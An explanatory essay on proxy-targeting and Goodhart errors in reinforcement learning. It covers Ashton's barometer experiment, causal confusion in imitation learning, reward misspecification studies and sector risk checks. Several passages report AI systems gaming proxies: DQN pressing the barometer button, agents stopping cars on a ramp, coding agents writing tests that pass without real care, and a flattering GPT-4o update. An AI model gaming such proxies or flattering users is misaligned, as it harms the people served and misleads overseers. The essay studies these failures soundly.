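# Proxy-targeting errors in high-stakes reinforcement learning, and how to check the causal model before deployment

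## How a learning system comes to act on a sign instead of a cause

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns from the results of actions. At each step, the system observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Training adjusts the system to make the total reward over time as large as possible. This produces a policy, the rule the system uses to choose an action based on what it observes. The system's builders want an outcome, such as a patient's survival or a repaid loan, and the reward is their attempt to express that outcome as a number.

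Such a system picks up whatever goes along with high reward. Some of those things bring the reward about and others only accompany it. A proxy is a measurable variable that goes along with the outcome but need not cause it, as a high barometer reading goes along with fine weather. Predicting from a proxy is often sensible. The trouble starts when the system can also change the proxy, and learns to do so as if the outcome would follow. That is a proxy-targeting error: acting to change a proxy in the false belief that the outcome will change with it. ("Belief", for a machine, is shorthand for the values that training has attached to its actions.)

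Economists know the pattern as Goodhart's law and social scientists as Campbell's law, usually worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Researchers can test whether learning algorithms make the same mistake as people, but they need a few ideas from the study of cause and effect to do so.

### Seeing and doing

A system can learn by trying actions itself or from logged data, which records past decisions, usually made by people or an earlier system, and their results. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) calls these "doing" and "seeing", and uses an invented clinic to show how much their answers can differ.

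The clinic has two treatments, A and B, and each patient has an age score spread evenly between 0 and 1. Physicians give A to the oldest fifth of patients and B to everyone else. A patient recovers on A if the score is below 0.4, and on B if it is below a lower threshold, say 0.3. Treatment A is better because it would cure 40% of patients if everyone received it, compared with 30% for B. But in the records, nobody who received A recovered, because all of them were old, while 37.5% of those who received B did. (These percentages are calculated from the setup, using 0.3 for a threshold that the source leaves as a symbol.) A system that learned from these records alone would prescribe B, the worse treatment.

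Age is the confounder here, meaning that it affects both the action taken and the outcome, so the two are correlated without one causing the other. Real medical records have the same problem, often with confounders that nobody recorded.

A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly affect which others. In the clinic example, arrows run from age to treatment, from age to recovery, and from treatment to recovery. An intervention sets a variable from outside, so its usual causes no longer affect it, and every arrow pointing into it is erased from the graph. If a coin flip decides the treatment, the arrow from age to treatment disappears, and any remaining difference in recovery is caused by the treatment. Statisticians write P(recovery | treatment) for the chance of recovery among people observed to have received a treatment, and P(recovery | do(treatment)) for the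 chance when someone imposes it. A proxy-targeting error mistakes the first probability for the second.

### A dog, a barometer and a button

*Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning* (Ashton, 2020) uses a deliberately small problem to test whether standard algorithms learn to act on a sign instead of a cause. Hal Ashton presented the work, with the same results, at a 2021 conference on agents and artificial intelligence.

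A dog in a Scottish house wants to go for a walk, wearing its coat if it rains but not if it is sunny. Air pressure, which is either high or low, affects both the reading on a barometer in the house and the weather in the next period. The barometer is right nine times in ten. The weather is sunny nine times in ten after high pressure and rainy nine times in ten after low pressure. Pressing a button on the barometer sets its next reading to high, whatever the pressure.

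The graph has arrows from pressure to the barometer, from pressure to the coming weather, and from the button to the barometer, but none from the barometer to the weather. Pressing the button is an intervention on the reading that removes the arrow from pressure to the barometer, so a high reading after a press carries no information about pressure.

*Discovering What You Can Control* (2026) defines an agent's "sphere of influence" as the set of observed variables whose later distribution changes when the agent imposes an action. The dog's sphere includes the barometer but not the weather. The trap arises because the dog can change the sign but not the outcome, and a shared cause keeps the two correlated only as long as nobody interferes with the sign.

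The dog can wait, press the button, leave with the coat, or leave without it. Leaving ends the episode. The reward for leaving without the coat is 8 in sun and −8 in rain, and the reward for leaving with it is −8 in sun and 4 in rain. Waiting and pressing the button each give a reward of −1. The discount factor is 0.95, so each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 5%.

Ashton trained two widely used algorithms, DQN (deep Q-network) and A2C (advantage actor-critic). DQN uses a neural network to estimate how much reward will follow each action in each situation. It stores past steps in a replay memory and trains on batches drawn from it. DQN is an off-policy method, which means it estimates the value of the best policy even if a different policy produced the experience. A2C is an on-policy method, which means it improves its current policy using experience that policy has just produced.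 Both ran with the default settings of a public software library, A2C for 20,000 episodes and DQN, which learns more slowly, for 100,000. Ashton trained each algorithm ten times with the pressure visible to the dog and ten times with it hidden, then measured the resulting strategies over 10,000 episodes.

In the first experiment, pressure in each period is independent of pressure in the one before, so the best strategy is to wait until the sign is good and then leave without a coat. (One table caption in the paper lists a different strategy as best, but the text and the results both support waiting.) In the second experiment, pressure stays the same from one period to the next with probability 0.75.

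| Setting | DQN: strategy (runs), mean reward | A2C: strategy (runs), mean reward |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, pressure visible | Waits for high pressure (10), 5.39 | Waits for high pressure (7), takes the coat when pressure is low (3), 4.80 |
| Experiment 1, pressure hidden | Presses the button when the reading is low (10), 2.05 | Waits for a high reading (10), 4.15 |
| Experiment 2, pressure visible | Coat or no coat according to pressure (10), 4.60 | Coat or no coat according to pressure (10), 4.58 |
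| Experiment 2, pressure hidden | Presses when the reading is low (8), presses unless reading and weather are both good (2), 0.87 | Goes by the reading, but waits if the reading is low and the weather fine (10), 3.58 |

DQN can solve the task when it observes the cause, pressure, but fails when it observes only the sign. It pressed the button in every run of the first experiment when pressure was hidden. When pressure was visible, it found the best strategy every time, more reliably than A2C did.

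### The sums behind the result

The paper's probabilities are simple enough to check by hand. Except for Ashton's measured means, the figures below are calculated from these probabilities.

After a genuine high reading, pressure is high with probability 0.9, so the chance of sun is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Leaving without a coat is then worth 0.82 × 8 − 0.18 × 8 = 5.12. After a press, the reading is high but the pressure is equally likely to be high or low, so the chance of sun is 0.50.

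| What the barometer shows | Chance of sun | Leave without coat | Leave with coat |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, genuine | 0.82 | 5.12 | −5.84 |
| Low, genuine | 0.18 | −5.12 | 1.84 |
| High, after a press | 0.50 | 0 | −2 |

Half of all episodes open with a high reading. A dog that presses when the reading is low earns 5.12 in that half and −1 in the other, an average of 2.06. A dog that waits for a genuine high reading earns 5.12 but waits one period on average, which leaves 4.12. Both figures ignore the discount. Ashton measured 2.05 and 4.15, which are close enough to leave little doubt that the trained dogs were following these two strategies.

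Pressing does more harm in the second experiment, where a low reading means that pressure is probably low and will probably stay low. If the dog presses, the barometer shows high, but the chance of sun on the walk is only 0.34. Leaving without a coat is then worth −2.56, and the press subtracts another 1. A dog that presses on every low reading averages 0.78, while one that never presses and takes its coat when the reading is low averages 3.48. Pressing made the reading uninformative in the first experiment, but here the high reading it produces goes with rain about two times in three, and the dog still leaves without its coat.

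A reward-maximising algorithm can settle on pressing the button because the dog observes the reading and the current weather, but not whether it has just pressed the button. A high reading produced by pressing therefore looks identical to a genuine one. A learner that gives both the value of a genuine high reading will estimate the value of pressing at −1 + 0.95 × 5.12 = 3.86, when the true value is −1. On a low reading, the coat is worth 1.84 and waiting about 2.73, so pressing the button appears to be the best option.

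In practice, the data also include the disappointing walks. Suppose a share q of the logged high readings came from presses. The apparent value of leaving on a high reading drops to 5.12(1 − q), and the apparent value of pressing drops with it. Pressing still beats wearing the coat until q reaches about 0.42. It also beats waiting throughout that range, because a press produces a high reading every time and a wait only half the time. The records can therefore contain quite a lot of contrary evidence without changing the decision, because the apparent values average that evidence with genuine successes.

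### What might explain the difference between DQN and A2C

Ashton offers a two-part hypothesis. First, replay memory stores each step without the action that preceded it, so it mixes good walks after genuine readings with poor walks after readings produced by pressing the button. Second, DQN is off-policy, so rewards earned by policies that leave the button alone also raise its estimates for policies that press it. A2C learns only from the rewards its current policy earns, and if that policy always presses the button on a low reading, it provides some of the missing information about the previous action.

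The arithmetic gives this some support. A dog that always followed the pressing strategy would raise q to one half, because it would cause half of its high readings itself. Pressing would then look worth 1.43, less than the coat. So if a learner trains only on data from its current policy, pressing more lowers the estimated value of pressing. A replay memory that still holds older experience can keep q lower. But the margin is thin, since even a dog choosing at random among the four actions would produce a q of 0.40. Ashton does not report q for his runs, and all ten failed, which is a more uniform result than one would expect from these calculations.

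Another possible explanation is that the two algorithms assign credit differently. DQN updates the value of a press using its own estimate of what a high reading is worth one step later. The bad walk that follows lowers that shared estimate, but DQN never attributes it to the press itself. Methods that learn from complete episodes instead credit an action with everything that actually came after it. University lecture slides by Stone note that such methods are "not harmed by Markov violations", meaning situations in which the current observation omits something that affects what comes next. A2C in its usual form learns from several steps of real reward before relying on an estimate, and episodes in the barometer problem are short. The two algorithms therefore differ in their memory, in whether they are on-policy or off-policy, and in how far they look ahead. A single comparison between them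 cannot show which difference explains the result. Varying one feature at a time would settle the question, but Ashton did not do this.

He also acknowledges that this is a toy problem, and that he used default settings and small networks with no memory, although reinforcement learning has methods for problems with hidden variables. Adding past observations and actions to what the dog can see may well solve the problem. It surely would in this house, because a single extra bit, "pressed last time", separates the two kinds of high reading. He adds that A2C's success may be an artefact of the environment, so the experiment does not establish that on-policy learning is safe and is not a sound basis for choosing an algorithm. It does establish that a standard algorithm, with a correct reward and a hundred thousand episodes of direct experience, can settle on manipulating a sign, and can do so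 in every run.

Ashton answers the charge of having built a straw man by arguing that real problems almost always contain hidden variables, and that an action's effects may last so long that no practical amount of added history would capture them. Memory is also only a partial cure because some hidden variables are confounders. The survey *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) separates these from hidden states. If a state is merely hidden, the system's own actions still have, on average, the effects they appear to have, and more observation helps. A confounder is something unrecorded that influenced both the action in the data and the result, so the association between the two is misleading however much data there is. The dog has the milder problem of a hidden state, because it made all its own choices and pressure affected them only through what the dog could see. A system that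 learns from other people's decisions may have the harder problem of confounding.

The same survey describes a related error, in which a driving agent learns to associate the colour of the sky with safe driving and then fails under Seattle's clouds. The agent relies on an unreliable sign, but proxy-targeting also requires an action that changes the sign, and the agent cannot change the colour of the sky.

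### Where the error belongs among Goodhart effects

Goodhart's law covers several different failures. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts them into four kinds by what breaks the link between the proxy and the goal.

- **Regressional.** The proxy equals the goal plus noise. Picking the cases with the highest proxy also picks the cases with the luckiest noise, so the goal falls short of what the proxy promised.
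- **Extremal.** The relationship held over the range in which people observed it and fails outside that range. An instrument that reads wind speed correctly in ordinary weather may read too low in a storm beyond its design limits.
- **Causal.** The decision-maker's own action changes the relationship. A planner who chooses sites for windmills from a map of wind speeds, and then builds too many in one place, slows the wind that the map recorded.
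- **Adversarial.** Somebody else, with other aims, exploits the choice of proxy. In the story behind the name "cobra effect", officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them.

The causal kind has three subtypes, depending on which variable the action changes: a shared cause of the proxy and the goal, a variable on the causal path between them, or the proxy itself. Manheim and Garrabrant call the third metric manipulation. Their example is a teacher who changes the grades, which doesn't improve anyone's learning and spoils the grades as a measure of it. Ashton classifies the barometer problem as metric manipulation, and it fits the definition exactly.

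Manheim and Garrabrant's distinction between selecting and intervening explains much of the difference between the dogs. Both rely on the barometer, but the A2C dog uses it to choose when to leave, while the DQN dog uses the button to set it. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that if a decision-maker overlooks a shared cause but only selects, the metric remains a valid proxy, and the oversight at worst adds noise or makes the metric fail at the extremes. Without the button, the DQN dog's confusion would do it no harm. A wrong causal model can therefore have no visible effect for a long time, until the system gains an action that changes the proxy.

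Proxy-targeting errors are the cases of metric manipulation in which the system's learned values are wrong about what the manipulation will achieve. Manheim and Garrabrant's category of causal Goodhart effects is looser, because they say it requires no misunderstanding. The windmill planner may know what windmills do to wind, and the teacher who changes the grades knows that the pupils have learned nothing. Later authors often use "causal Goodhart" more narrowly. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026), which is about coding agents, applies it where the proxy and the objective share a common cause and optimising the proxy does not change that cause. Its example is a language model that writes unit tests, the small programs that check whether other code works. Among human programmers, good tests accompany good code because the same care produces both, but a model can write tests that pass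 without that care.

Manheim (2018), in *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, expected causal mistakes like this to appear in full deployment but not in limited tests, because test environments are well specified and people usually choose the available actions with the right causal understanding already in mind. Ashton's dog example shows that a toy world can produce the error if it includes a hidden cause and a button. Few ordinary test environments contain either, so a weaker version of Manheim's point still holds. Ashton suspected that reinforcement learning researchers had given causality so little attention because the field's standard games have a straightforward causal structure.

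### A false belief and a wrong reward are different faults

The dog's reward was correct. It was based on actual walks in actual weather, and pressing the button could not increase it. The error was in the value that DQN had assigned to the button. In most of the well-known stories about misbehaving learning systems, by contrast, the system predicts the results of its actions well enough, but the reward is for the wrong thing.

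Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, studied that second fault almost in isolation. They generated many small artificial environments, each with a true reward and proxy rewards at varying distances from it, and tracked the true reward as they optimised the proxy harder. In 19.3% of their experiments the true reward first rose and then fell. Their method, value iteration, uses the environment's real transition probabilities, so the policy pursues the wrong goal without any mistake about what its actions do. They cite Ashton's paper as an earlier example of Goodhart's law in reinforcement learning, which is fair under the broad use of the term. However, their measure compares a proxy reward with a true one, so it would not detect the dog's error in the barometer problem, where the two rewards are the same.

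When the reward is wrong, the training score keeps climbing while the outcome gets worse, so nobody can detect the fault from the score alone. When the causal belief is false, the policy scores poorly once it acts in the real environment (2.05 where 4.15 was available). That makes the error easier to notice, but only for someone who can run the policy and knows roughly what a good score would be. Nobody can make this check before release on a system trained on logged data, because they have only the estimated value, which contains the mistake. The two faults also need different remedies, since a better reward would not have helped the dog and a better causal model would not have helped the policies of Karwowski and colleagues.

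Real systems often combine a causal mistake with a wrong reward, because the reward is itself something that people or machines have inferred from data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) sketches such a case. To train a language model, developers commonly build a second model, the reward model, which learns from examples to score answers. Suppose that long answers tend to be good because informative answers run long. The reward model may then learn to score length, and the language model will produce longer answers that are no better. The language model's own estimates are accurate, since length does raise the score. The causal mistake is in the reward model, which treats length as if it made answers good and so gives the wrong reward. The same paper predicts that this kind of failure will look much like the ordinary regressional kind in performance curves, so a falling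 curve would not show which of the two had occurred.

A coding agent may write empty unit tests because its developers reward it for tests that pass, which is a fault in the reward. Even if they reward working software, the agent may add tests because it has learned from past projects that adding tests makes software work, which is a fault in its causal model. The two faults can be hard to distinguish in a hospital. For instance, a reward built from patients' test results may partly reflect how ill they already were, so that a treatment gets credit for the condition of the people who usually receive it.

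## What the error means for real systems, and how to judge a system's exposure

Proxy-targeting errors are hard to notice because the number that people watch improves. In Ashton's barometer problem, every reading after a press is high, but the sun still shines only half the time. Someone who watched only the barometer would think the dog was doing well. A hospital that displays blood pressure every hour but reviews deaths once a quarter could miss the error in the same way, and medicine has a history of drugs that improved a marker but increased deaths. Detecting the error requires counting the outcome separately from the proxy, over enough cases to tell a real difference from chance.

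A natural response to doubts about a policy is to collect more data. More data reduces chance variation, but it doesn't supply a confounder that the records leave out. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* writes the problem as two averages. Let s be the recorded situation, a the action, R the reward and u the hidden variable, and sum over the values of u:

- from the records: E[R | s, a] = Σ E[R | s, a, u] × P(u | s, a)
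- under intervention: E[R | s, do(a)] = Σ E[R | s, a, u] × P(u | s)

The first average weights each kind of case by how often it occurs among cases that received the action, and the second by how often it occurs among all cases. The builders need the second average, but collecting more of the same records gives a more precise estimate of the first.

If the clinic that gave treatment A to its oldest patients had not recorded their ages, its records would make the better treatment look worse. Having ten million records instead of ten thousand would reduce the margin of error without correcting the bias. Data from a few hundred patients assigned to treatments by coin flip would be a better guide.

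Scale adds to the harm because a policy applies its mistake to every case it handles, while a doctor with a mistaken theory applies it only to their own patients. In spring 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because their software might slow for standing water on a faster road and then drive into it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026). Regulators estimated that 100% of those vehicles had the defect, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*. Nobody has shown that this was a proxy-targeting error, but such an error would spread in the same way.

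Shared software also spreads good driving and quick repairs. The Los Angeles Times cites Waymo's own figure that its cars are 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians, and Fox Business reports that the whole fleet had an interim update by the day of the first flooding incident. But a quick repair may not work. *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (Chen, 2026) reports that in November 2026 NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, began examining whether a 2025 software recall had stopped Waymo's cars from passing stopped school buses. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, a registry entry that cites the regulator, places most of the reported incidents after the date Waymo said the fix was fully deployed. That count alone can't show whether the fix worked, because nearly a year of driving followed that date.

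Uniform decisions also remove the comparison that might expose a mistake. When doctors disagree, similar patients receive different treatments, and someone can compare the results. Once every hospital follows one policy, new records no longer include similar patients who were treated differently.

### When more information makes a driver worse

Developers usually test a policy on records they held back from training. Those records come from the same decision-makers as the training data, so a misleading correlation in the training data also appears in the test, and the policy can score well because of its mistake.

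*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) is the best-known demonstration. It studies behavioural cloning, in which a network learns, without a reward, to predict an expert's actions from what the expert could observe. In its opening example, a car's dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The light predicts braking almost perfectly in the recordings, so a network that can see the dashboard may learn to brake when the light is on. When that network drives, the light stays off until something applies the brake, so the car fails to stop for a pedestrian. A network that cannot see the dashboard has to learn from the road, and drives better.

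De Haan and colleagues used the brake light only as an illustration. They ran their experiments on two simulated control tasks, MountainCar and Hopper, and three Atari games. They trained identical networks on the same demonstrations in two versions of each task, one of which added the expert's previous action to the input (in the games, as a small symbol on the screen). Every network reached almost zero error on held-back demonstrations. The networks that didn't see the previous action approached the expert's performance as the number of demonstrations increased, while those that did see it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the network that saw the previous action had lower prediction error but also scored lower in play.

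The driving results reproduce those of Wang and colleagues, who used a near-photorealistic video game and gave only some networks the car's own past positions.

| Input | Prediction error on held-back records (perplexity) | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With past positions | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 6.49 ± 5.72 |
| Without past positions | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 ± 0.78 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

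The network that predicted better on held-out data drove about half as far and collided nearly twice as often, although the collision counts vary widely. Anyone who chose between the two by their predictions on that data would have picked the worse driver.

A cloned driver that waits for the brake light treats a sign of the expert's action as its cause. Proxy-targeting errors have the same root, though this is not strictly one of them because the driver isn't trying to change the light. The remedy for one also applies to the other. De Haan and colleagues trained one network to act under every possible choice of relevant inputs, then found the right choice by running candidates in the environment and comparing their total rewards. This took tens of episodes on MountainCar and Hopper. Asking the expert what to do in situations where the candidates disagreed also worked on those two tasks, but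 not in the Atari games. They tested the method only in simple, artificial settings.

Later researchers accepted the diagnosis and looked for less demanding solutions. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) focuses on the previous action, which it calls a widespread source of the problem, and proposes a method that needs no access to the environment during training. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) again describes policies that have low error on recordings but perform poorly in use. Its method does not require querying an expert, but it does require control over the state in which each run starts.

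### What a more capable agent does with a wrong reward

Builders often check a small version of a system and then train a larger one. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether the results of such a check still hold for the larger system. They built nine flawed rewards across four simulated settings: road traffic, the response to COVID, insulin dosing and an Atari game. Some rewards gave the right considerations the wrong weights, some substituted a different measure for the intended one, and one covered only part of the road. They trained agents on each flawed reward, scored them on the intended reward, and varied the size of the networks by factors of a hundred to ten thousand.

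With five of the nine rewards, larger networks did worse on the intended reward, and in four of those five the change was sudden. In one traffic simulation, learned policies controlled some of the cars joining a highway. The intended reward was a short average commute, and the flawed one was a high average speed. Smaller networks merged their cars, which slowed the other traffic slightly, and showed no sign of what larger networks would do. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp, which kept the more numerous highway cars moving fast but left the ramp passengers stuck.

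The flawed and intended rewards were positively correlated in most cases, including cases where larger agents did worse, so correlation gave little protection either. Factors besides size also mattered. In the Atari game, longer training lowered the intended reward, even though the same flawed reward had caused no trouble as networks grew. In the traffic task, finer control over acceleration also lowered the intended reward.

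The count of five depends partly on which intended reward the researchers chose. In the insulin simulation, larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar, and failed only because the intended reward was based on a patient's expected costs for insulin and hospital visits. Many doctors would prefer the larger networks' treatment. Four rewards caused no misalignment in the main comparison, and Karwowski and colleagues also found reversals in only a minority of their experiments. So reversals are not inevitable, but testing a weaker agent cannot rule one out.

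These agents had a wrong reward rather than a false causal belief, but with either fault, a stronger agent can find ways to move a proxy that a weaker one missed. A team should therefore repeat its checks after any increase in model size, training time, sensor quality or precision of control. Automatically comparing the agent with an older, trusted policy is a poor substitute for these checks. Pan and colleagues tried three detectors of this kind on five tasks, and each scored below 60% on at least one task, where guessing would score 50%.

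### Five questions to ask before training

Builders can judge much of a system's exposure before they train anything, if they question the people who know the process.

1. **Can the system's actions change the signals it reads?** List every input and every part of the reward beside every action, and mark each pair where the action can move the signal. Include effects that pass through people, such as a nurse who takes more measurements once a drug starts. If no action moves any signal, a proxy-targeting error is impossible, though confounding may still produce bad choices.
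2. **Who made the logged decisions, and on what unrecorded information?** Ask the decision-makers what they looked at and compare their answers with the database. Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Reinforcement Learning*, give socioeconomic status as a confounder that medical records may omit. Decisions made at random, or by software whose inputs somebody saved, leave much less to hide.
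3. **How late and how rarely does anyone see the outcome?** When outcomes are slow, builders tend to fill the reward with quicker signals, and each of those may be a proxy. Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, name sparse and delayed outcomes as a reason why rewards for medical systems are hard to design. A late outcome also means that many people receive the bad action before anyone notices.
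4. **Can anyone undo a bad action?** Consider how long it takes to notice and reverse the action as well as whether reversal is possible in principle.
5. **Can the system experiment safely?** It must be able to try an action and its alternative on comparable cases without unacceptable harm. A simulator counts only as far as somebody has shown that it responds to actions as the real process does, because a simulator built from confounded records may reproduce their mistake.

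Adding up points would be a poor way to combine the answers because each one affects the risk differently. An action that moves a signal makes the error possible, while unrecorded reasons and late outcomes make it more likely to arise and persist. Irreversibility determines how much harm it does. Safe experiments can offset the other weaknesses because they show what an action does even when the old records are incomplete, but only if they measure more than the proxy.

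### How the sectors compare

| Sector | Do actions change the signals? | Who made the logged decisions? | When does the outcome appear? | Can anyone undo a bad action? | Are safe experiments possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical dosing | Yes, drugs move the measurements directly | Clinicians, partly on bedside impressions | Blood sugar in minutes, survival in days or years | Often not | Only in a supervised trial |
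| Driving | Yes, the car changes its own view and other drivers react | Human drivers or earlier software | Crashes at once, but rarely | Not after a collision | Mostly in simulators |
| Trading and lending | Yes, orders move prices and loan terms move arrears | Traders and loan officers | Prices in seconds, repayment over years | Trades at a cost, loans seldom | With small trades, less so with loans |
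| Industrial and energy control | Yes, equipment acts on its own sensors | Operators and existing controllers | Energy use at once, wear after years | Settings yes, damage no | Within hard safety limits |
| Assistants and recommenders | Yes, output shapes ratings and habits | Earlier versions of the system, and users | Clicks at once, lasting benefit late or never | Rankings yes, advice already followed no | Easy for clicks, harder for welfare |

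**Clinical dosing** has the worst answers. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used the records of 3,608 patients to learn when to start vasopressin, a drug that raises blood pressure. Doctors usually add it to norepinephrine, which also raises blood pressure. The reward combined death in hospital with blood pressure, norepinephrine dose, lactate (a blood marker) and an organ failure score. Vasopressin can raise blood pressure and reduce the need for norepinephrine even if it doesn't make the patient more likely to survive, so part of the reward depends on measurements that the drug changes directly.

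Among 10,217 patients elsewhere, the learned rule would have started vasopressin in 87%, while clinicians started it in 31%. Patients whose care matched the rule had lower odds of dying (odds ratio 0.81). That is encouraging, but the records lacked the source of infection, the time taken to control it and some of the clinicians' own judgement. Kalimouttou and colleagues calculate that an unmeasured confounder could explain the result if it raised both agreement with the rule and mortality by more than 45%. A doctor's unrecorded sense that a patient is dying could plausibly have an effect that large. The result also lost statistical significance when they weighted every part of the reward equally or used two-hour time steps instead of one-hour steps. They had not tested the rule on new patients, and they call for randomised trials before bedside use.

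Other dosing policies are at a similar stage. *Reinforcement Learning for Intraoperative Hypotension Management* describes a policy that recommends fluids and drugs during surgery, and cites strong associations between low blood pressure and later kidney injury. Those associations alone don't establish how much kidney injury a drug would prevent by raising blood pressure. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* reports higher estimated rewards than clinicians achieved, but the policy learned from past records. Veeva's registry entry for *AI Clinician XP2* lists a 64-participant study in which intensive-care doctors evaluate a sepsis system running in real time.

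Insulin dosing has the advantage that blood sugar responds quickly and doctors can measure it directly. *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, a randomised trial by Ying and colleagues, compared software with senior physicians in 149 adults with type 2 diabetes. The review *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* reports that over five days, patients spent 76.4% of the time in the target range with the software and 73.6% with the physicians. It describes the software as driven by machine learning but does not identify it as reinforcement learning. The trial still shows that a supervised experiment is feasible for insulin dosing, although five days is too short to reveal long-term complications.

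**Driving** already uses reinforcement learning commercially. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes it, along with a simulator and an automated critic, as part of the training behind the company's commercial cars. Waymo (2026) explains that replaying a recording can't show the effect of an action, because the recorded traffic doesn't respond to the car. The company therefore uses simulated traffic that reacts, and Waymo (2026), in announcing a new simulator, says its software has driven billions of virtual miles. How much protection this gives depends on how realistic the simulator is. Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026) reports that Waabi, a competitor, claims a realism score of 99.7% by its own method, and that other companies don't publish comparable measurements.

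The evidence of deployment is less clear in **trading, lending and industrial control**. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* reports successes in finance and control but concludes that reinforcement learning is not yet widely applicable in production. Firms may run systems that they don't describe in public. Either way, examples of the error are easy to construct. Suppose a lender's policy monitors missed payments and can grant payment holidays. Granting them will reduce missed payments, because a borrower on a holiday has no payment to miss, but the debt may be no more likely to be repaid. Similarly, a cooling system can bring a temperature sensor's reading into range by blowing cold air at the sensor while the far end of the room overheats. The cooling error is much easier to catch, because an engineer can put a second thermometer in the room the same day. The lender may wait years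 to learn whether its loans are repaid, and it has no repayment records for the applicants it refused.

**Assistants and recommenders** are already in wide use, and their builders can experiment more freely than those of the other systems in the table. A company can show two versions to randomly chosen users and save every input. But if the test counts only clicks or approval, it will reliably find the version that gets more of them, which may not be the one that serves users best. Pan and colleagues cite YouTube, where an emphasis on watch time harmed users' satisfaction. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after it made the model too flattering.

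### When to use a simpler method, or none

Some answers leave no good reason to use reinforcement learning. If no action changes the signals and each decision is independent of the others, an ordinary prediction model with a fixed threshold will usually do, and people can trace its mistakes more easily. A company choosing between two reminder letters can send them at random and count the replies to each. Where engineers understand the physics of a process, a conventional controller with hard limits is the safer starting point, and learning can adjust its settings within those limits.

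A learned policy should not act when all five of these conditions hold: its actions change the signals, people chose the logged actions for unrecorded reasons, the outcome appears late, the harm is irreversible, and nobody can experiment safely. A chemotherapy schedule learned entirely from old records, with no trial planned, would meet all five. Software could still forecast a patient's course for a doctor who makes the decision, but the doctor would need to avoid choosing treatments merely because they improve the forecast.

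Simple rules can be worse than learned ones. Kalimouttou and colleagues compared three simple rules for starting vasopressin, such as waiting until lactate passed a set level, and all three were associated with significantly higher odds of death than the clinicians' own decisions. But that comparison relies on the same records, so it may share their hidden confounders. A learned policy can also suggest a simple idea worth testing. The vasopressin policy started the drug at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute, while clinicians waited until 0.37. A randomised trial could test whether starting earlier saves lives by comparing an early start with usual care, without any hospital having to run the policy.

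## Writing down the causal model and finding its doubtful arrows

Before a team trains or tests a policy, it should write down what it believes causes what. These beliefs already determine which measurements the system receives and which past cases count as comparable, and writing them down lets other people check them. Bareinboim and colleagues distinguish the mechanisms that run an environment from an agent's diagram of them. A team's causal graph is always such a diagram, and much of the value of drawing it comes from finding the arrows that might be wrong.

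### The sepsis dosing problem

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure triggered by an infection. Blood pressure often falls, and doctors respond with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise it by narrowing blood vessels. Researchers have made many attempts to learn the best doses from hospital records, and most of these attempts follow the setup of the AI Clinician, a 2018 system.

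*Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) describes a typical version, using records of 18,377 intensive care stays. At each step, the system receives 38 facts about the patient, 33 of which change over time, such as vital signs and lab results. It then chooses one of five levels of fluid and one of five levels of vasopressor, giving 25 possible actions. The reward is 100 if the patient survives and 0 otherwise.

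### Drawing the graph

1. List the actions, the signals, the outcome and the suspected hidden variables. Signals include everything the system observes and everything that enters the reward. Give the outcome a date. Sun and Tang's reward counts survival to discharge or to the end of the recorded trajectory, which runs at most 52 hours past the onset of sepsis, so on that wording a patient who died in the second week could count as a survivor.
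2. Fix the time order. If staff measure something repeatedly, draw a separate node for each occasion, such as blood pressure before the dose and blood pressure after it. Arrows can only run forward in time. For laboratory tests, record both when a nurse drew the blood and when the doctor saw the result, since the doctor could not have reacted any earlier.
3. Draw the arrows with people who know the process. For each pair of variables, ask whether the second would change if somebody could change the first and nothing else. Put the question to several experts separately, because their disagreements point to the doubtful arrows. Leave an arrow out only for a stated reason. An arrow allows an effect of any size, including a tiny one, while a missing arrow asserts that there is no direct effect at all.
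4. Mark each arrow as tested by experiment, supported by theory or assumed. A correlation in the records earns no better mark than "assumed", however strong it is. For an experiment, note which patients it covered and over what range of doses.
5. List every variable the policy would change, and follow the arrows from each one to see whether a directed path leads to the outcome. A directed path is a chain of arrows that all point the same way.

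The table below shows a possible first draft for sepsis. The marks are illustrative, and a hospital team would need to check each one against published trials, including trials that assigned patients to different blood-pressure targets.

| Arrow | Reason | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Severity → lactate and blood pressure | A failing circulation raises lactate and lowers pressure | Theory |
| Severity → death | Sicker patients die more often | Theory |
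| Earlier lactate and blood pressure → dose | Doctors look at both when they choose | Theory |
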